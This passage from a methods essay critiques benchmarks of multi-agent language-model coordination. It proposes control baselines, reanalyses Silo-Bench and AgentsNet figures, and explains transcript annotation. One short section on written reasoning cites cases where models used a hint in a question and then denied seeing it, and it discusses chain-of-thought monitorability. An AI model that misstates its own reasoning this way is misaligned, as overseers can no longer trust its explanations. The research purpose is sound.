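AgentsNet has a single scaffold, so s is 1. Testing on hundreds of new graphs would show precisely how the ten models rank under its prompt, but not whether that ranking would hold under a different one. It might not, since a warning about saboteurs in the consensus game lowered one model's success rate by 16 points. A designer who has 300 runs per model and wants to rank the models themselves should consider using 150 graphs with each of two prompts. This halves S/s and doubles T/t, but T/t is already small with so many graphs.

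## Adding baselines that separate coordination from other causes

A network can fail a colouring task because its agents never agree on who chooses first, which is a coordination failure. It can also fail because an agent overlooks something it read three rounds earlier, writes an answer that the checker can't parse, or understands every message but reasons badly. Strict scoring gives all of these failures a zero. A designer can separate the causes by rerunning the same instances with one thing changed. The table lists such controls, with the extra model calls each one needs for a 16-agent AgentsNet colouring run, which itself takes 112 calls.

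| Control | Informative result | Explanation it rules out | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | The score drops | The agents never needed to communicate | 16 |
| One agent with the whole graph | It succeeds | The task is too hard for the model | 1 |
| One agent with all 16 neighbour lists | It succeeds | The model cannot combine separate pieces of information | 1 |
| Coded algorithm | It succeeds | The instance is unsolvable in the rounds allowed, or the checker is wrong | 0 |
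| Supplied instructions | The network still fails | The agents only lacked a method | 112 |
| Twelve rounds instead of six | The network still fails | The agents ran out of time | 208 |
| Another channel | The network still fails | The original channel was the obstacle | 112 |

The first four controls together take only 18 calls, so there is little reason to omit them.

Formatting and lost context need separate checks. For formatting, a designer can enforce a template and count retries, as described earlier. Lost context is harder to detect in AgentsNet because the model receives the whole conversation at every call but may still overlook information in it. Just before the final question, the program could give each agent a list of every fact it has received. If scores rise with the list, the agents had the information but lost track of it.

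### Taking the messages away

The no-message baselines calculated earlier give the score of an ideal rule, so the agents must be run without messages to measure how a particular model does. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for ALEM, a survival game for teams of three agents. Some goals in the game require several agents to act together or in quick succession, while a single agent can reach the rest. The benchmark scores the two kinds of goals separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. The table shows each model's scores on the hardest setting, with the coordination score first.

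| Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, other goals | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced or switched off | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by 70 percent and its score on other goals by only 16 percent. The smaller drop on other goals shows that removing messages did not simply make the agents worse at the game. Reducing the reasoning lowered both scores for both models, so its effect is more general. Removing private notes, which tests memory, seems to have hurt only Gemini's coordination, but the drop from 17.5 to 13.1 is uncertain because Gemini had ten runs per setting.

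AgentsNet has no such second score, but a designer could add one by asking each agent a question it can answer from its own prompt, such as how many neighbours it has.

### Giving one agent the whole problem

If a single agent given all the information also fails the task, the network's failure is weak evidence of bad coordination. If the single agent succeeds, something about splitting the problem must have caused the network to fail, but the cause could be either the fragmented information or the conversation between agents.

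Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated these two with mazes on a grid of six by six cells. They tested 32 models in three conditions:

- One agent receives the complete map.
- One agent receives two copies of the map, each with about half the cells hidden. Together, the copies show everything.
- Two copies of the model receive one partial map each and have up to 50 turns to agree on a route.

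The difference between the first two conditions measures how well a model combines scattered information. The third condition uses the same information as the second, but the agents have to communicate it. About half the models solved nearly all the mazes with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two partial ones. Almost all did worse again in pairs. In one failed conversation, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

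However, the last comparison changes more than communication. The pair had to agree on every move before making it, whereas a single agent could review its whole route once before submitting. Davidson and colleagues removed one other possible cause by letting the agents use any output format and having another model extract the route from the conversation.

Single agents and teams may also differ in how much computation they get. A network with 112 model calls has many more chances to notice a mistake than an agent that answers once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave single agents and teams the same maximum total number of steps, so a single agent had proportionally more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. Under this limit, teams did 57 to 81 percent better than single agents on a set of financial tasks, but 2 to 15 percent worse on a benchmark of software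 repairs. For AgentsNet, a designer could let the single agent revise its answer until it has used as many tokens as the network.

### Silo-Bench: data split among up to 100 agents

Silo-Bench combines several of these controls. Liu and colleagues wrote generators for 30 computing tasks, divided into three levels by the communication they require.

| Level | Efficient way to communicate | Examples |
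|---|---|---|
| I, aggregation | All agents report to one, which combines the results | Largest number, majority vote |
| II, neighbour exchange | Each agent passes results to the next in line | Running totals, moving average |
| III, global shuffle | Any agent may need data from any other | Sorting, matrix multiplication |

Each agent receives a share of the data, and the shares are the same size for every team, so 100 agents have 50 times as much data in total as two. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of six team sizes (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), three channels (direct mail, broadcasts and shared files) and three open models. They ran all 30 tasks once in each of the 54 configurations, for a total of 1,620 runs. The table gives the success rate, the average percentage of agents that submitted exactly the right answer.

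| Model | All runs | Level I | Level II | Level III | 2 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.9 | 27.4 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 34.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 8.2 | 20.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.3 |

Level III is hardest for all three models, but the tasks differ in more than communication. All ten Level I tasks need the same simple pattern of reports to one agent. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate was 100 percent on the majority vote, 93 percent on the largest number and 6 percent on a checksum, which combines the binary digits of every number in the data.

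A missing report could explain part of this gap. An agent with reports from 90 of 100 others probably still has the largest number, while a checksum with one missing report is almost certainly wrong. But counting the numbers within a given range also requires every report, and its success rate was 71 percent. Most of the checksum errors are therefore more likely to come from arithmetic than from coordination. A designer could confirm this by having each agent process its own share and using ordinary code to combine the results. If the answer is still wrong, the agents made errors in their calculations.

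Liu and colleagues also report that agents interact less in large teams, when they need to coordinate most. They divide the number of messages by the number of ordered pairs of agents, N(N − 1). For DeepSeek-V3.1, this ratio fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. Multiplying the ratio by N − 1 gives the messages per agent, which rose from about 3 to 14. A team of 100 can complete a Level I task with a ratio of 0.02, because 99 agents can each send one report to the remaining agent and receive one answer. The low ratio at 100 agents therefore doesn't show that they communicated too little on these tasks.

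The soft scores also need checking. Liu and colleagues use them to conclude that agents gather information but fail to combine it. Every combination of channel, level and team size has the same number of runs, so DeepSeek-V3.1's average soft score should be the same however the runs are grouped, but it is 47 across channels, 59 across levels and 60 across team sizes.

### Does coordination explain the collapse?

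To separate coordination from task difficulty, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent, which answered without communicating. They define the relative coordination cost as

1 − (team's success rate) / (single agent's success rate).

On Level III, a team of two GPT-OSS-120B agents succeeded 41 percent of the time, and a single agent succeeded 80 percent of the time. Splitting the problem therefore cut the success rate by about half (1 − 41/80 = 0.49). The next table gives the results for the easiest and hardest levels. In each row, the single agent has the same total data as a team of that size.

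| Team size | Level I, single | Level I, team | Level I, cost | Level III, single | Level III, team | Level III, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 15% | 80.0 | 41.0 | 49% |
| 5 | 93.3 | 65.0 | 30% | 73.3 | 22.0 | 70% |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 33% | 60.0 | 9.0 | 85% |
| 20 | 63.3 | 48.0 | 24% | 43.3 | 7.0 | 84% |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 46% | 26.7 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

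Liu and colleagues conclude that coordination, not task difficulty, drives the performance gap, but this is too strong for Level I. The single agent never has to coordinate, yet its success rate fell from 96.7 to 20.0 percent, a factor of 4.8, as the input grew. Over the same range, from 2 to 100 agents, the team's rate fell by a factor of 8.2, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for the growing difficulty of coordination. The claim holds up better on Level III, where the team's rate fell by a factor of 5.9 between 2 and 20 agents and the single agent's by only 1.8, which leaves a factor of 3.2.

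These factors show how large the declines are, but the causes may still differ. An agent's share averages 312 tokens, so a single agent replacing a team of 100 reads about 31,000 tokens. If the task with the longest share, 1,856 tokens, ran at every team size, the single agent's input would have reached about 186,000 tokens for a team of 100, more than its context window of about 128,000. In a well-organised team, each agent reads only its own share, and on Level I the collecting agent also reads 100 short reports. Such a team could outperform the single agent, so Liu and colleagues are wrong to treat the single agent's score as an upper bound.

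The cost of 100 percent at 100 agents on Level III is also uncertain, because the single agent probably succeeded in only three runs. All the single-agent figures are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 runs for each.

### Two sets of results for the same model

For GPT-OSS-120B, the team results used to calculate the coordination cost do not match the summary results. The table shows both sets, averaged over the three levels, and the coordination cost each implies.

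| Team size | Team, summary | Team, cost comparison | Cost from summary | Cost from comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.4 | 61.7 | 61% | 31% |
| 5 | 28.0 | 44.7 | 65% | 43% |
| 10 | 14.0 | 27.4 | 80% | 61% |
| 20 | 13.2 | 23.0 | 72% | 52% |
| 50 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 83% | 73% |
| 100 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 56% | 65% |

The team averages in the cost comparison are 45.7, 26.0 and 13.2 percent for the three levels. The best single channel in the detailed results reached only 34.9, 18.5 and 9.7 percent, so choosing the best channel would not explain the difference. The version that Liu and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 has the same mismatch.

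In both sets of figures, teams of every size did much worse than a single agent, so having to coordinate does lower this model's performance. It is unclear whether the loss grows with team size, because it rises from 31 to 65 percent in the comparison figures but starts at 61 percent and ends at 56 percent in the summary figures. Liu and colleagues report similar trends for the other two models, but the appendix that should contain those single-agent results omits them.

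The mismatch also affects their main argument. They point out that the single agent's average success rate differs by only 15 points between Levels I and III, while the team's differs by more than 18. But the 15 comes from the cost comparison and the 18 from the summary. A gap of three or four points between the two would be weak evidence. In the cost comparison, the team's rate differs by 32.5 points, which supports the claim far better. The raw run records would show which set of figures is right.

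### Changing the channel, the time limit and the prompt

DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well with broadcasts and direct mail, and GPT-OSS-120B did better with direct mail. DeepSeek-V3.1 had its lowest success rate, 31.5 percent, with shared files. The other two models did slightly better with files than with broadcasts (16.0 versus 14.4 percent, and 9.5 versus 4.5 percent). The weaker models did poorly with every channel, so their results can't be explained by one awkward way of sending messages.

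A communication channel can also change what information each agent has. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* includes a condition that sends AgentsNet messages through a central hub, which changes the channel but also shortens the paths between agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov try to hold information constant in their study by using one model without web search on 100 prediction-market questions.

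A higher round limit would probably not have helped the Silo-Bench teams. In the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed in detail, successful teams took 8.3 rounds on average and failed teams took 12.7. The limit was 100, and many agents submitted too early.

Liu and colleagues also tested three additions to the prompt, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and direct mail.

| Addition | Level I | Level II | Level III |
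|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 39.9 | 11.5 |
| A round for planning before sharing data | 64.3 | 47.2 | 17.8 |
| A reminder of the available actions each round | 65.1 | 41.3 | 12.1 |
| A suggestion to keep a shared workspace | 63.7 | 44.6 | 14.9 |

Planning raised the Level III success rate from 11.5 to 17.8 percent, but this gain is uncertain because each configuration was run only once. Liu and colleagues take the remaining failures as evidence of limits in the models rather than the prompt. But none of the additions gives the agents a procedure to follow. Telling them to send all local results to agent 0 and wait for its reply would have been a stronger test.

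Such an instruction would also test their surprising result about leaders. On Level III, teams in which one agent received far more messages than average never succeeded, while 33.3 percent of the other teams did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the leader was overwhelmed. However, leaders may have emerged more often on harder tasks or in larger teams, which could also explain the failures. Assigning a leader in a randomly chosen half of the runs would rule out this explanation.

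*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAS-BENCH, a companion benchmark that tested a fuller set of changes on a single task. Each agent sees one segment of a list, and the team must put the whole list in order. Agents communicate through broadcasts, direct messages or a shared store. Several of the researchers also worked on Silo-Bench, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted correctly 24 percent of the time.

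Success in MAS-BENCH dropped sharply as teams grew. Agents lost track of their shared state, followed different conventions and did not stop consistently. Yang and colleagues then added a procedure called CAMOC, in which agents share information with the team's needs in mind, exchange facts about the whole dataset early, and commit to a result only once, after verifying it. For sorting, agents might share how many numbers each has and their range, so that they could work out who should collect which part of the sorted list. CAMOC made teams more successful and efficient with different models, most of all with the shared store. Since the models stayed the same, at least some of the original failures came from how the agents organised their work.

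### Supplying an algorithm

Rachmut and colleagues examined supplied instructions most systematically, using the AgentsNet code. They generated 15 graphs of 16 agents, five from each family, and allowed 2D + 1 rounds for every task. Along with the usual versions of colouring, matching and vertex cover, they set a harder version of each that asks for the best possible solution:

- Three-colouring offers three colours, whatever the maximum degree.
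- Maximum matching asks for as many pairs as possible.
- Minimum vertex cover asks for as few coordinators as possible.

In the five-agent example, the pair Q–S alone is a maximal matching but not a maximum one, because P–Q and R–S would make two pairs. Agents cannot always recognise an improvement like this from their own neighbourhood, so the optimal versions may require information from the whole network.

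The instructions came from a known algorithm, which consists of a main procedure and several helper functions. One helper for colouring, for example, picks a free colour at random, or the colour least common among the neighbours if none is free. The agents received one of five levels of instruction:

1. no instructions, as in AgentsNet;
2. a description of the helper functions in ordinary language;
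3. the helper functions in pseudocode, an informal version of program code;
4. the main procedure in pseudocode, without the helpers;
5. the complete algorithm in pseudocode.

For comparison, the researchers ran the algorithm itself as a Python program with no language model. It served as the coded baseline.

A colouring's error is E², where E is the number of clashes it has beyond the fewest possible for that graph. The published figures average ln(1 + E²) over the graphs, so a graph with no extra clashes contributes 0, one extra clash contributes 0.69, two contribute 1.61 and three contribute 2.30. Only extra clashes count because some graphs cannot be coloured without a clash. For instance, four agents who are all neighbours must have at least one clash if they have only three colours, so one clash there counts as no error.

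For matching, the ordinary version similarly counts edges between two unpaired agents, and the optimal version counts missing pairs. The published formula for minimal vertex cover is unclear, like the validity rule discussed earlier. It could be read as ignoring uncovered edges, which would give an empty cover no error, or as penalising agents that a perfect cover rightly leaves out. The vertex-cover results therefore deserve less weight.

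The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on the ordinary tasks, with standard errors. Lower is better.

| Instructions | Colouring | Minimal vertex cover | Maximal matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 ± 0.43 | 2.74 ± 0.44 | 1.03 ± 0.34 |
| Helpers in words | 0.55 ± 0.26 | 2.21 ± 0.34 | 0.78 ± 0.31 |
| Helpers in pseudocode | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.40 | 0.80 ± 0.30 |
| Main procedure | 1.05 ± 0.33 | 2.34 ± 0.38 | 1.85 ± 0.46 |
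| Full pseudocode | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 3.48 ± 0.25 | 2.61 ± 0.49 |
| Coded baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the optimal tasks, Rachmut and colleagues used two source algorithms: the same local heuristic, based on maximal independent sets, and a distributed depth-first search. The search assigns answers one agent at a time and revises earlier choices when it meets a conflict. Standard errors here range from 0.11 to 0.44.

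| Instructions | 3-colouring, heuristic | Maximum matching, heuristic | Minimum cover, heuristic | 3-colouring, search | Maximum matching, search | Minimum cover, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 1.24 | 2.90 | 2.35 | 1.24 | 2.90 |
| Helpers in words | 1.92 | 1.11 | 2.35 | 3.15 | 1.02 | 4.23 |
| Helpers in pseudocode | 1.56 | 1.01 | 3.29 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| Main procedure | 2.49 | 1.37 | 2.83 | 3.47 | 1.72 | 3.97 |
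| Full pseudocode | 1.89 | 1.85 | 3.68 | 2.38 | 2.37 | 1.54 |

The results only partly support the conclusion in Rachmut and colleagues' shorter conference abstract that partial instructions consistently outperform both extremes. Describing the heuristic's helpers in words lowered Gemini's error on all six tasks, but only the improvement on ordinary colouring is clearly larger than chance. Across both tables, instructions lowered the error in 19 of 36 comparisons with uninstructed agents and raised it in 17. Instructions from the heuristic lowered it in 15 of 24 comparisons, and instructions from the search in 4 of 12.

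All forms of instruction improved Llama 3.1 8B's results on the ordinary tasks, while Qwen 2.5 7B's hardly changed. Both small models still did worse than Gemini.

### Inventing a procedure and carrying it out

Agents without instructions have to invent a procedure, agree on it and carry it out. Instructions remove some of this work, so comparing runs with and without them helps to locate the failure.

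Much of the agents' trouble with ordinary colouring was in finding a method, since they could do most of the work once they knew the steps. With the same graphs and number of rounds, pseudocode for the helpers lowered Gemini's error from 1.99 to 0.34, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. Because all agents received the same text, it is unclear whether they needed a better method or just a shared one. Giving neighbouring agents different but equally good instructions would show how much sharing a method contributed.

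Agents given full pseudocode have almost nothing to invent. Python code running the same algorithm solved every ordinary instance, so the agents' remaining errors must come from carrying it out. On matching, Gemini did worse with the full algorithm than with no instructions, by 2.6 standard errors. Rachmut and colleagues suggest that detailed specifications constrain the model's reasoning. Bookkeeping is another plausible cause, because an agent has to remember which neighbours have committed and which stage of the algorithm it has reached, for up to nine rounds on a graph with a diameter of 4. One mistake can also mislead neighbours that assume every agent is following the algorithm exactly.

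To test whether the errors come from poor bookkeeping, a designer could have ordinary code keep the records and show them to the agent each round. If the errors disappear, the model can make the decisions but cannot reliably keep track of the state. A second control would add irrelevant text of the same length as the pseudocode, since a longer prompt may itself hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and stronger models may follow long specifications much more reliably.

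### Why the coded search lost to some agents

On some of the optimal tasks, Gemini agents had lower errors than the depth-first search running as code. This search always finds an optimal solution with enough time, but Rachmut and colleagues stopped it after 2D + 1 rounds, the same number the language-model agents had.

That is far too short for a search that deals with one agent at a time. On a graph with a diameter of 4, the limit is 9 rounds, so a search that moves to one new agent per round reaches at most 10 of the 16 agents, even if it never has to backtrack. In the worst case, it has to try a large share of the 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) ways to colour 16 agents with three colours. The language-model agents all worked at the same time, so each could at least settle on a reasonable answer.

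The heuristic finished in time but also had some error on the optimal tasks, because it stops at the first acceptable solution. In the five-agent example, it might produce the single pair Q–S, and its rules would not make it look for two pairs.

The results in ALEM also suggest that scoring higher than a coded baseline is impressive only if the code suits the task and the time limit. Tessera and colleagues' baseline was a scripted policy that could see the entire game. On the easiest setting, it collected 31.1 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 18.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the hardest, it collected 11.4 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for Gemini.

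A better baseline for the optimal AgentsNet tasks is full-information gathering run as code, in which each agent sends its neighbours everything it knows in every round. After D rounds, each agent searches all possible solutions and chooses the best, breaking ties alphabetically. For 16 agents, there are at most 65,536 sets of coordinators or 43 million colourings, which ordinary code can search easily. The agents all reach the same optimal solution with D + 1 rounds to spare.

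## Reading transcripts to find why a network failed

Rerunning a benchmark with one condition changed can show that the agents lacked a method or needed more time, but finding where a particular run went wrong requires reading what the agents wrote. An AgentsNet run logs every message, along with any private reasoning an agent writes before its messages and final answer. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide to an open-source tool for reading such logs, notes that these logs help explain why an agent fails as well as how often.

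### Two agents who each thought the other was taken

In one AgentsNet run, eight copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pair up. In round 2, Kyle told its neighbour Dorothy about an agreement to pair with Timothy, and Dorothy told Kyle about plans to pair with someone else. Both arrangements fell through, but the two never wrote to each other again. Both gave "None" as their final answer, although they could have formed a pair.

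The strict score for this run is 0. If the other six answers were consistent, the soft score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The scores would be the same if two agents had misread the rule for answering "None", so finding the cause requires reading the log.

The log also shows that Kyle and Dorothy made different mistakes. Dorothy relied on an outdated statement from Kyle. Kyle treated an intention to pair as enough, counting Dorothy in its final reasoning among neighbours who had paired up or "were pursuing other options", but the prompt allows "None" only if all neighbours already have partners.

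Grötschla and colleagues see this as harmful trust in neighbours' information. But doubting the messages would have helped little, since both may have been true when sent. Asking again later would have helped more, and the five rounds given to eight agents left time after round 2 for a question and a reply.

### Three findings from AgentsNet

Grötschla and colleagues analysed transcripts from Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. They found that agents struggle to agree on a strategy, generally accept what their neighbours tell them, and help neighbours to resolve conflicts.

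Some networks agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents chose a strategy in their private reasoning and followed it without telling anyone. A colouring run with eight copies of o4-mini had both problems. In the first round, an agent named Henry wrote to all its neighbours: "PRIORITY: 42. Please reply with your priority number." In its private reasoning, Henry planned for agents to pick random numbers to decide who chose a group first, but the neighbours received only the message. One neighbour, Kyle, guessed its purpose and picked 7.

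Henry's message did not say whether high or low numbers go first, or how to break ties. Joseph and Rachel both picked 17, and Richard gave no number. Henry had the full list only in the last round, too late for agents to take turns. Meanwhile, others had announced groups on their own, and Joseph, Kyle and Timothy did not end up in the groups they had announced. Grötschla and colleagues do not report whether the final colouring was valid. Henry also did not need the numbers, because he could have proposed alphabetical order, which has no ties, in the first message.

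In another colouring run, Samuel and Tyler both moved to Group 3 to escape a crowd in Group 2, and then found that Lauren and Anna had proposed Group 3 too. They told each other that their messages had crossed, but the conflict remained because they had no rule for who should stay and who should move. Agents in LoopBench's rings get stuck in the same way when they all switch colour together.

Jeremy's false claim about a star-shaped graph is the clearest AgentsNet example of agents accepting wrong information. Other studies have counted similar failures. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts descriptions of failed collaborations into 16 themes. In 109 descriptions, agents moved without confirming a layout, and in 64 they stated wrong counts without confirmation. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several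 agents answer the same question. A minority that was right at the start failed to change the group's answer in 13.5 percent of debates and succeeded in 5.8 percent.

Full-information gathering depends on agents accepting information from each other, so accepting a claim is a fault only when the claim conflicts with the agent's own prompt or with earlier messages.

The example of helping comes from a colouring run in which two neighbours, Bobby and Brandon, both proposed Group 4. Kayla, a neighbour of both, warned each of them that one had to choose another group. In the published part of the warning, Kayla didn't say which one, so both could have moved to the same new group. If Bobby and Brandon had also sent their proposals to each other, they would have known about the clash a round before the warning arrived. Grötschla and colleagues do not report whether the warning worked.

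Grötschla and colleagues chose their five published examples as illustrations and give no counts. All five come from o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public dataset contains graphs rather than transcripts, so anyone who wants counts has to run the benchmark again. The researchers' code includes a tool that prints the conversation between any two agents.

### Turning examples into counts

A designer can find out how common each failure is with the following procedure.

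1. Draw failed and successful runs at random, in fixed numbers for each task and network size. Hide the outcome from the annotators as far as possible.
2. Ask the annotators to describe in their own words what went wrong in a few dozen runs.
3. Write a rule for each label, including the evidence it requires. Allow several labels per run, and an "unclear" option.
4. Have two annotators practise on other runs and then label the sample independently.
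5. Calculate their agreement on each label before they discuss their differences. Publish the original labels along with the final ones.

The AgentsNet examples suggest some labels to start with.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained method | An agent's plan needs others to follow a rule that it never sends them | Henry's priority numbers |
| Outdated information | An answer relies on a neighbour's earlier status, which has since changed | Dorothy's belief that Kyle had a partner |
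| Unchecked claim | An agent adopts a claim that conflicts with its prompt or earlier messages | Jeremy's star |
| Simultaneous switch | Neighbours leave one group for the same other group in the same round | Samuel and Tyler |

Annotators are less likely to miss an unexpected kind of failure if they first describe failures in their own words. Pitre and colleagues had three annotators do this for each of 200 failed debates, and 93.4 percent of the errors they described matched a detailed label in the existing scheme. Difficult cases can be handled as in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), where annotators marked every label they were unsure of, then discussed those cases until everyone agreed, without taking a vote.

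The sample needs successful runs because they contain errors too. Pitre and colleagues had a language model label errors in 500 successful debates without seeing the outcome, and it found at least one in 91.2 percent of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successful and failed debates. Agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 8 percent of successful debates and 60 percent of failed ones, so this is a much better candidate than reasoning errors for a cause of failure. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for labelling failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only large gaps.

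The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each applies a label to 30 percent of runs. By chance they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, κ is (0.90 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.76.

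Agreement on kinds of failure is often much lower:

- In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), κ was initially about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases.
- In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models labelled failures on six tasks, with κ between 0.23 and 0.64. Human experts settled the conflicts.
- Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, report 0.62 for the main category, using a version of κ for three annotators. Their annotators had practised on examples with known labels.

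### Failure categories in Silo-Bench

Liu and colleagues labelled Silo-Bench runs in two stages. Code applied a rule for each kind of failure, and two annotators then reviewed a selection of runs.

- Premature submission means that an agent submits before it has information from enough others. One agent submitted a checksum after receiving data from 28 of 100 agents.
- Failure to agree means that the agents submit more than one answer. One team of 100 produced 12 different checksums, although 86 agents gave the same one.
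- Computation error means that the log confirms that an agent received all the data, but its answer is wrong. One agent counted 619 numbers in a range instead of 620.

A run can have several labels. The published counts and percentages imply a sample of 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded and 148 failed. The last column of the table is calculated from those counts.

| Label | Runs | Share of all 301 runs | Share of the 148 failures |
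|---|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | 112 | 37.2% | At most 72% |
| Failure to agree | 90 | 29.9% | 61% |
| Computation error | 86 | 28.6% | 58% |

The share of failures is more informative, because the share of all runs depends on how many successes the sample happens to include.

The overlaps show that some successful runs must also have a failure label. Of the 90 runs without agreement, 67 also had a premature submission and 52 a computation error, so at least 29 had all three labels. Another published overlap is the 45 runs with both a premature submission and a computation error. The number of runs with at least one label is therefore at least

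112 + 90 + 86 − 67 − 52 − 45 + 29 = 153.

Only 148 runs failed, so unless a count is wrong, at least five labelled runs succeeded. Their label must be premature submission, since the other two labels require a wrong answer or conflicting answers. An agent can submit early and still be right. In one successful run, five agents sent their results to agent 0, which calculated the average and sent it back. The recipients needed only that reply, but a rule that counts how many agents each has heard from would mark them as premature.

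The label "failure to agree" describes the agents' final answers, not why they differ. An agent that submits too early or miscalculates will usually give a different answer from the others, so that run also gets this label. If the agents disagreed because some lacked data, adding a round of voting would address the disagreement but not the missing data.

The annotators reached a κ of 0.87, which is high for this kind of work. The rules are more mechanical than most, and code alone can check whether answers differ. Liu and colleagues give one figure for the whole scheme. Separate figures would show whether the annotators also agreed on what counts as enough information, which is harder to judge.

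Successful and failed runs also looked alike in other ways. Agents verified results in 98.7 percent of successful runs and 95.9 percent of failed ones, and discussed strategy in 93.5 percent of successful runs and 87.2 percent of failed ones. Yet Liu and colleagues describe two successful runs in which agents confirmed their understanding before moving on, and write that this discipline was "entirely absent in failed runs". That is hard to reconcile with the verification rates, unless they define confirming understanding differently from verifying results.

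### Did the agents have the information?

Liu and colleagues argue that agents hold the information but fail to combine it, and they cite the gap between full and partial correctness as part of their evidence. That gap is weak evidence because of how they calculate partial scores.

On the simplest tasks, the partial score is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the right one. Suppose 100 agents each hold ten random numbers between 0 and 1,000 and must find the average of all the numbers. An agent that has data from only 28 agents will typically be off by about 15, which is 3 percent of an average near 500. Its answer would usually fall within a 5 percent tolerance and count as nearly correct, even though the agent is missing most of the data.

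On the hardest tasks, the partial score is the length of the longest correctly ordered part of the answer, as a share of the total length. If the task is to sort 100 numbers, an agent that has all of them but lists them in random order will score around 16 percent on average. An agent that has only 16 of them and sorts those perfectly will score the same. Liu and colleagues treat partial scores of 8 to 16 percent in large teams as confirmation that agents have the information but fail to combine it, but the scores also fit agents that combine what they have correctly and lack the rest.

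The computation-error label is better evidence, because it requires a log confirming that the agent received all the data. In 86 runs, at least one agent had all the data and still answered wrongly. But one such agent in a team of 100 is enough for a run to get the label, and 45 of these runs also had a premature submission. More runs had a premature submission than a computation error, so missing information may be at least as important.

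To settle the question, a designer would need a record of what each agent had when it submitted:

1. For each agent, list the shares of the data that had reached it, directly or through others. A correct subtotal counts as the data behind it.
2. Compare every received value with the original data, since an agent may calculate correctly from a neighbour's wrong figure.
3. Count right and wrong answers separately for agents with complete and incomplete information.
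4. Give the information from each wrong but fully informed agent to a fresh copy of the model as a clean list.

The claim would hold if most wrong answers came from fully informed agents. If fresh copies of those agents then succeeded with the same data but without the long conversation, the original agents had probably lost track of the data. If the copies failed too, the calculation was too hard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction for whole groups by comparing discussions among agents with different facts against a single agent that has all the facts from the start. The logs would let researchers make the distinction for each agent.

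### Written reasoning as evidence

We know from the log that Kyle received Dorothy's message. Kyle's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing the hint.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by removing steps from models' written reasoning. For most general-purpose models, removing a step changed the answer less than 18 percent of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the model behind Henry, it changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks, and 24 percent of the time on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Henry's reasoning may therefore be a better guide than most, but the result could differ for conversations between agents. According to *Transparency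 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of such tests, so designers can't simply look up a figure for their model.

### Editing one message and rerunning

A designer can test a suspected cause by changing one message and rerunning the rest of the conversation. In Jeremy's case, the program removes his last message from the other three agents' conversations and asks each agent the final question again, which takes only three calls. If Douglas and Stephen go back to "Yes" and Danielle still answers "No", the network succeeds.

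*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) stresses that the step where a failure appears may not be the one that decided the outcome. Kyle and Dorothy's failure appears in their final answers, but the natural messages to edit are the ones they sent in round 2. The program could add "Tell me if this falls through" to both and continue from there. Running three more rounds and the final question takes 32 calls for eight agents, compared with 48 for a complete run.

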